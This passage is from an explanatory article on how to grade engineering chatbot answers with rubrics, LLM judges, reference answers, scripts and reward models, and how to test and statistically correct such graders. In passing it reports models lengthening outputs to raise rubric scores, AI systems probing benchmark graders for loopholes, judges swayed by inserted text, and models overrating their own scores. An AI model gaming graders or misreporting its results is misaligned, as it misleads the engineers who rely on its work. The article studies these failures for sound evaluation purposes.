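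Rubrics for individual questions can be much more specific. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read research papers and extract a research goal and a list of requirements from each. A second model narrowed each list to ten requirements, which formed the rubric. A third model then wrote a research plan from the goal alone, and a grader checked the plan against each point of the rubric. Machine-learning experts approved 84% of the rubrics for their field. For 70% of the goals, they also preferred the plans of a model trained on these grades to those of the same model before this training.

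An engineering team could apply the same method to its manuals and standards by having a language model draft the rubric and an engineer correct it. The correction is essential because the experts did not approve the remaining 16%.

Goel and colleagues also had to limit the length of the plans, because training on rubric scores made them much longer. A longer plan is likely to cover more points. Their score is the share of points met, which would be dangerous for many engineering answers. A trench answer that meets nine points out of ten would score 90% even if the point it misses is the slope. Critical values therefore need to be pass-or-fail points that no other point can offset.

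How well a rubric works also depends on the model that applies it. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested LLM judges, with and without rubrics, on the work of research agents, which search for evidence and write reports. The best overall scores were 54.5% for judging the use of tools and 47.5% for judging the final reports. The judges had particular trouble noticing claims that the evidence didn't support.

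### An LLM judge with a reference answer

An LLM judge with a reference answer only has to check whether two texts agree. It doesn't need information about the slope limit for Type C soil to determine that "34 degrees from horizontal" matches "1.5H:1V" and that "1H:1V" does not.

NVIDIA uses this method for its own technical training data. To teach Nemotron 3 Ultra mathematics, NVIDIA had another model write solutions to 95,164 problems and an LLM judge compare them with the reference answers. NVIDIA kept only the solutions judged correct, about 545,000. It used the generative reward model to score chat answers. NVIDIA's 2024 pipeline divided the work in much the same way.

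The main drawback is still that an engineer has to write or approve the reference. If the reference is short, the judge may also penalise an answer for including a correct condition that the reference doesn't mention.

LLM judges are not fully consistent either. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0, which should make its output most repeatable. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on computer-use tasks and found that repeating the same judgement at a higher temperature changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. Having several judges vote was of limited help because they tended to make the same mistakes, even though at least one judge was right in 99% of cases.

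### Calculation, simulation and tests

*Beyond Leaderboards* uses LLM judges only for criteria that software can't compute. This is a good rule for engineering because a short script can check many values exactly and give the same result every time.

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, applied a stricter rule to 26 long engineering tasks. All scores come from running the work, comparing its geometry or simulating it, and never from an LLM judge. They point out that LLM judges can favour their own outputs, miss errors in code and be swayed by inserted text. The benchmark grades its five physical-engineering tasks as follows:

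- **Computer-aided design (three tasks):** the AI system reconstructs parts from drawings or scans, and software compares their geometry with that of the true parts. A part can look right and still have a wrong dimension.
- **Concrete buildings:** the system improves a procedure for sizing structural members, which the grader runs on ten unseen buildings of 6 to 20 storeys. A design gets a score for its cost only after it passes the structural and detailing checks.
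- **Electric aircraft:** a simulator flies the design in 34 hidden conditions, with different missions, winds and manufacturing variations.

On average, models scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the cases they could test during their work, and their predictions of their own hidden scores were 21 points too high. A team that checks a chatbot's design procedure only on the example in the question could also overrate it.

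Such tests take a lot of expert work to build. The task writers had a master's degree or PhD in their field, at least ten years of experience, or both, and three people reviewed each task. Cole and colleagues also looked for loopholes in the grading by having AI systems try to get high scores without doing the engineering.

A simulation can find only the failures it models. If it leaves out corrosion, a design that will rust through can still get full marks. A chatbot's written answer is harder to grade this way because software must first extract the values and units from the text. The software may then check the numbers correctly but miss a dangerous instruction in the next sentence.

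### One answer about a beam

Suppose a steel beam spans 6 m on simple supports and carries 10 kN per metre, including its own weight. An engineer asks for the largest bending moment and the maximum deflection the project specification allows.

The moment is wL²/8 = 10 × 36 / 8 = 45 kN·m, where w is the load per metre and L is the span. The specification limits deflection to span/500, or 12 mm, and to 8 mm if the beam supports glazing. The chatbot's answer is well written but has three faults. It uses wL²/12, the formula for a beam with fixed ends, and gets 30 kN·m. It applies the common deflection limit of span/360, or about 17 mm, and doesn't mention glazing.

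The table shows which faults each grader could catch given only the question, the answer and whatever the last column describes. The entries are judgements based on how the methods work, not test results.

| Grader | Wrong moment | Wrong deflection limit | Missing glazing rule | Work for engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Unreliable | No | No | None |
| Scalar model with better-qualified raters | Somewhat better | No | No | Thousands of ratings, once |
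| Generative reward model | Likely | No | No | None |
| Generative model with a principle | Likely | If the principle states it | If the principle states it | One principle per type of question |
| LLM judge with a rubric | Likely | Likely, if listed | Likely, if listed | One rubric per question |
| LLM judge with a reference answer | Likely | Likely | If the reference includes it | One reference per question |
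| Calculation script | Yes | Yes, if the script has the limit | No, unless it checks for the rule | One script per type of calculation |

The first three graders can't catch the second and third faults because the specification isn't in the prompt. If the team adds the relevant page of the specification, a generative model has a fair chance of catching all three faults.

The amount of expert work also depends on how often the question changes. A reference answer of 45 kN·m no longer applies once the span becomes 7 m, but a script for simply supported beams works for any span and load. Rules such as the one on glazing suit a rubric because an engineer can write them once and reuse them for every beam in the project. For this question, it would be sensible to combine a script for the moment and the limit with a rubric point for the glazing.

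### What a fast reward model still does well

Wang and colleagues estimate that a generative reward model needs more than 100 times as much compute as a scalar one for a single judgement. Their best results came from averaging 32 judgements, which takes more than 3,200 times as much. They consider generative models useful for evaluating small samples, but much less practical when speed or compute matters.

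Scalar models are still useful for sorting large batches. Suppose a company has 100,000 logged chatbot answers and wants to build a set of reference answers from the good ones. A scalar model can quickly filter out those that ignore the question, ramble or break off halfway. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's high accuracy on RewardBench's Chat pairs suggests that such models detect these obvious faults well. A script, an LLM judge or an engineer can then check the remaining answers.

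For this job the pass mark should be low, and someone should read a sample of the rejected answers, because the model may favor long answers and reject a correct reply such as "Every 1,000 running hours". The model doesn't have to be large. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model did about as well as Nemotron-4-340B-Reward on RM-Bench in 2024, so a small recent model is a more sensible choice than a deprecated one that needs 16 GPUs.

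## How can a team test a reward model before relying on its scores?

A team can test a reward model on the team's own questions in four steps. The team first checks whether the model scores right answers above nearly identical wrong ones, then measures how much the score changes when only the style of an answer changes. Next, it compares the model's scores with marks from at least two experts, and finally it uses those marks to correct the model's average score. A model accurate enough to rank chatbots may still be too inaccurate to approve single answers.

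### Pairs that differ in one thing

The first step starts with answers that an engineer has approved. For each one, the team writes a copy that differs in a single detail and is wrong because of it:

| What changes | Approved answer | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Tighten to 85 N·m | Tighten to 58 N·m |
| Unit | Tighten to 85 N·m | Tighten to 85 lb·ft (about 115 N·m) |
| Condition | An engineer must design slopes beyond 20 feet | An engineer must design slopes beyond 30 feet |
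| Edition | The limit in the edition the contract names | The limit in the edition before it |

RM-Bench applies the same idea to mathematics and code, but a team's own pairs can contain the errors that matter in its field.

An engineer should check every altered copy, because some changes are harmless and others create a contradiction. For example, changing 85 N·m to 63 lb·ft leaves the torque the same. Such pairs are still useful as controls, since the score should hardly change. But if a copy gives the trench slope as 1:1 and still calls it 34°, the model could mark it down for the mismatch, even with no information about the slope limit. The angle has to change to 45° as well.

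Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, list 19 kinds of edit that a team could borrow, including near misses, errors of magnitude and old information presented as current. They edited about 60% of the claims in a long report and left the rest unchanged. Eight LLM judges, given the cited web pages, rejected roughly 86% of even the subtlest edits. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the pages did support. A test with only wrong claims would not have revealed these mistaken rejections.

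A large share of the pairs should test units. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 school mathematics gradings from each of two judges, which were given the correct answers. Gemma-2-27b had a false positive rate of 15% and GPT-4o had a false negative rate of 10%, and all of these errors involved units.

If the answer depends on a document, the team can score each pair of answers twice, once with the real passage and once with a passage altered to make the other answer right. For example, one version of the manual for pump P-204 would give 1,000 hours and the other 4,000. A model that uses the passage should reverse its choice, while one that ignores it will choose the same answer both times and be right in exactly half of the comparisons.

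### How many pairs are enough?

The team then measures pairwise accuracy with the score it plans to use. For Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, this is the unrounded correctness score, not the weighted total. The team should decide beforehand how to count ties.

Suppose the model is right on 60 pairs out of 100. For small samples, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval, which for an observed share p in n trials is

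$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 50% to 69%, so the result is hardly distinguishable from guessing. The same 60% on 400 pairs gives 55% to 65%, which rules out guessing but still describes a poor grader. A model that is right on 90 pairs out of 100 has an interval of 83% to 94%.

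The team will also want separate results for units, values, conditions and editions, but these are less certain because each uses fewer pairs. If the model gets 15 of 25 pairs right, the interval is 41% to 77%. Four altered copies of the same answer also aren't four independent tests, so 100 pairs from 25 answers leave more uncertainty than the formula suggests.

To test a pass mark, the team should also count how many approved answers fall below it and how many altered copies reach it. A measure that combines both kinds of error, such as F1, can hide how often each occurs. In Leung and colleagues' test of factual support, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar F1 scores (0.67 and 0.65), but GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of supported claims while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%.

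### Right answers in other styles

In the second step, the team rewrites approved answers to be shorter, longer or plainer, and measures how much the scores change. Every rewrite must keep all the values and conditions, because the correctness score also covers completeness.

The shifts are easiest to interpret next to the effect of a real error. Here are some invented scores for the bolt answer:

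| Version | Right? | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| Approved answer | Yes | 3.1 |
| Same content, shorter | Yes | 2.6 |
| Same content, longer, with headings | Yes | 3.4 |
| Approved answer with 58 N·m | No | 3.0 |

The wrong torque lowers the score by 0.1 points, while style changes it by up to 0.8. With a pass mark of 3, the short correct answer fails and the wrong one passes. A team that found this pattern in most of its answers couldn't use the score to approve them.

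The average shift can mislead because rises and falls cancel out. If half the answers gain 0.5 points and half lose 0.5, the average is zero even though every score has moved. Averaging the sizes of the shifts, regardless of direction, avoids this.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to the pairs in RewardBench. In one case, swapping the formats that give away the right answers to its mathematics problems reduced accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 by the usual method. Its accuracy on mathematics and code fell from 86.6% to 65.9%, averaged over all the changes.

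A chatbot would not write some of those changes, such as a comment reading "# bad" after each line of correct code. With ordinary paraphrasing, the same model lost only 4.9 points on these subjects. That figure is probably a better guide to everyday use, but it measures how well the model ranks two answers after both have changed. Wu and colleagues found that some changes moved the scores a lot without reversing many choices, so a pass mark is more vulnerable than a ranking.

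### Agreement with experts, and between experts

For the third step, the team draws a random sample of the chatbot's real answers, because the altered copies are wrong on purpose and don't show how well the reward model grades usual answers. At least two engineers mark each answer separately, without seeing the reward score or each other's marks.

The team then measures how closely the engineers agree with each other and how closely the model agrees with each engineer, using the same measure and the same answers. If the engineers agree with a kappa of 0.5, then 0.5 is about as much as the team can expect from the model. If they agree at 0.84, as the two energy experts did, a kappa of 0.5 for the model means that it makes many errors the engineers don't.

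Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, turn this comparison into two tests with fixed thresholds. The experts must first agree with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67. Alpha is similar to kappa but also works with more than two raters and with missing marks. The researchers then test the automatic judge on answers not used to develop it, and it must reach an F1 score above 0.70.

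In a news reporting application, two experts sorted cited sources into six types with an alpha of 0.83, and a judge built on their standards reached an F1 of 0.81. The judge agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for two judges without those standards. Some of that gap comes from differing definitions, because the other two judges were not given the experts' definition of a good source. The company was also testing its own method. The experts' standards helped less with whole responses, where the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

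When experts disagree, Goldfarb and colleagues look for unclear wording in the marking guide and revise it. A team can put the revised guide into an LLM judge's prompt, but with an ordinary reward model it can only adjust the pass mark. The team should choose the pass mark using one part of the expert-marked sample and measure error rates on the rest, because a pass mark tested on the same answers used to choose it will look more accurate than it is.

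Agreement across a mixed set of questions can also overstate how well the model picks the best answer. If some questions are easy and others hard, the model and the engineers will both give higher marks on the easy ones, even if they disagree about which answer to a question is best. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes this pattern of strong overall agreement and weak ranking within each set of answers. A team that wants to pick the best of several drafts should measure agreement separately for each question.

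### Why ranking chatbots is easier than passing an answer

Suppose a grader passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Chatbot A is right 80% of the time and chatbot B 70%. The expected pass rates are:

- A: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 80%
- B: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 75%

The gap has shrunk from ten points to five, but the order is still right, and with a few thousand answers, chance is unlikely to reverse it. The same grader is a poor safeguard for single answers, because 16% of the answers from B that pass are wrong (0.12 / 0.75).

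This works only if the grader treats both chatbots alike. Suppose the grader passes 70% of B's wrong answers because B writes in a more polished style. B's pass rate then rises to 84%, above A's 80%, although A is still the better chatbot. Grading more answers only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found both situations in practice. Five LLM judges compared answers from nine systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, each with a human user's vote. The last column, calculated from the published rank correlations, shows how many of the 36 pairs of systems each judge put in the same order as the votes did.

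| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Rank correlation | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 |

The first two judges often disagreed with individual voters but ranked the systems almost as the voters did. Part of that disagreement must come from the voters, since one person's preference is a noisy standard. The votes also measure preference rather than correctness, so a low kappa doesn't show that a judge was wrong. Luna's ranking was not much better than chance. For 16 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, even the largest samples did not reliably give the voters' order.

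*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on biology questions with known right answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two LLM judges rated Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate, and neither confidence interval included zero. Both judges were much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers than in Gemma's. A team that compares two chatbots should therefore have experts mark answers from both and calculate the grader's error rates for each chatbot separately.

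### Correcting the average

The fourth step uses the expert marks to correct the grader's average. The method, prediction-powered inference, takes the average over all the answers and adds the average difference between experts and grader on the marked sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - f_j\right)$$

N is the number of answers, n is the number that experts have marked, f is the grader's mark and y is the experts' mark. Both marks must use the same scale, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

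Suppose the grader passes 80% of 2,000 answers. Experts mark a random sample of 100 of them and pass 70, while the grader passes 82 of the same 100. The grader's pass rate on the sample is therefore 12 points too high. The method assumes the same error across all 2,000 answers, so the corrected pass rate is 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.82) = 0.68.

The uncertainty depends mostly on how often the grader and the experts disagree. If the grader passed 16 answers that the experts failed, and failed 4 that the experts passed, the 95% interval is about 60% to 76%. The experts' 100 marks alone would give 70%, with an interval of 61% to 79%, so the other 1,900 grades add little precision here.

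A refined version, PPI++, gives the grader's marks less weight when they are a poor guide to the experts' marks. Arawjo estimates how many expert marks the combined data are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \dfrac{n}{N}\right)}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the experts' marks. In the example ρ² is about 0.24, which makes the 100 marks worth about 129. If ρ² were 0.6, they would be worth about 233. Arawjo advises aiming for at least 0.4 and considers a grader below 0.2 not worth using.

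The sample must be random, and nobody should use it to adjust the grader or its pass mark. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 expert marks for each system or condition and recommends at least 30. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the correction can be biased if the sample differs from the answers the team wants to assess. They prefer a formula based on the share of right answers the grader passes and the share of wrong answers it fails. This formula still works if the sample has a different proportion of right answers, but it can be less precise, and it requires those two shares to be the same in the sample and the answers being assessed.

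The correction can be necessary even when agreement is high. Arawjo had six LLM judges score 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. The judges' average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters, which many researchers would accept. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human marks for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had been slightly too generous on one topic and slightly too harsh on another. After correction with 30 human-marked essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

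The correction applies only to averages. Each answer keeps its original score, and a corrected figure of 68% doesn't show which of the 2,000 answers are wrong.

### Redpine's evaluation

*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, October 2026) gives an example of this with real experts. Dorm and Vesterbacka tested their company's search service for scientific papers. Claude Opus 5 answered 179 biomedical questions, once with web search alone and once with Redpine's service as well. Each question had a list of two to four claims that a good answer must make.

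The main grader was Claude Sonnet 5, an LLM judge. A second grader, Jev, returns verdicts without writing text. Neither is a reward model, and both had the list of required claims, which Nemotron-4-340B-Reward would not normally have.

According to the judge, Sonnet 5, the service raised the share of required claims in the answers by 10.0 points, with an interval of 5.8 to 14.2. That interval doesn't account for the judge's errors. Three experts then marked a sample of the answers. The average kappa was 0.59 between the judge and an expert, compared with 0.48 between two experts. Dorm and Vesterbacka don't conclude that the judge is better than the experts, because low agreement among experts is easy to exceed. The experts' alpha on whether an answer made a claim was 0.53, below the 0.80 the researchers had set in advance, so the researchers did not declare the judge adequate.

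With prediction-powered inference, the estimated gain was 15.5 points, but the interval ran from −1.9 to 33.0, so the corrected result is compatible with no gain. The interval is so wide because the judge rated the two answers as equal on 88 of the questions and the experts marked only two of these, so each of the two had to represent about 44 questions. A team can avoid this by having experts mark many of the cases that the judge rates as equal, even though they seem less interesting.

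### What a paper should report

Arawjo and Fiedler both provide reporting checklists for LLM judges, and most of their points also apply to reward models. A paper that uses reward scores for engineering answers should report:

- the exact model and version, which of its scores the authors used, and any weights, rounding or pass mark
- the text the model received, including any passages from manuals or standards
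- pairwise accuracy on altered answers for each kind of error, with the number of pairs and an interval
- how far the scores moved when only the style changed
- who the experts were, how they marked, how well they agreed with each other, and how well the model agreed with them on the same answers
- the share of right answers that failed and of wrong answers that passed, separately for each system
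- the raw and corrected averages with their intervals, the size of the expert-marked sample and how the authors chose it

For the invented case above, the team would report the main result like this: "The reward model passed 80% of 2,000 answers. After correcting this rate with expert marks on a random 100 of them, we estimate that 68% were acceptable (95% interval 60% to 76%)."
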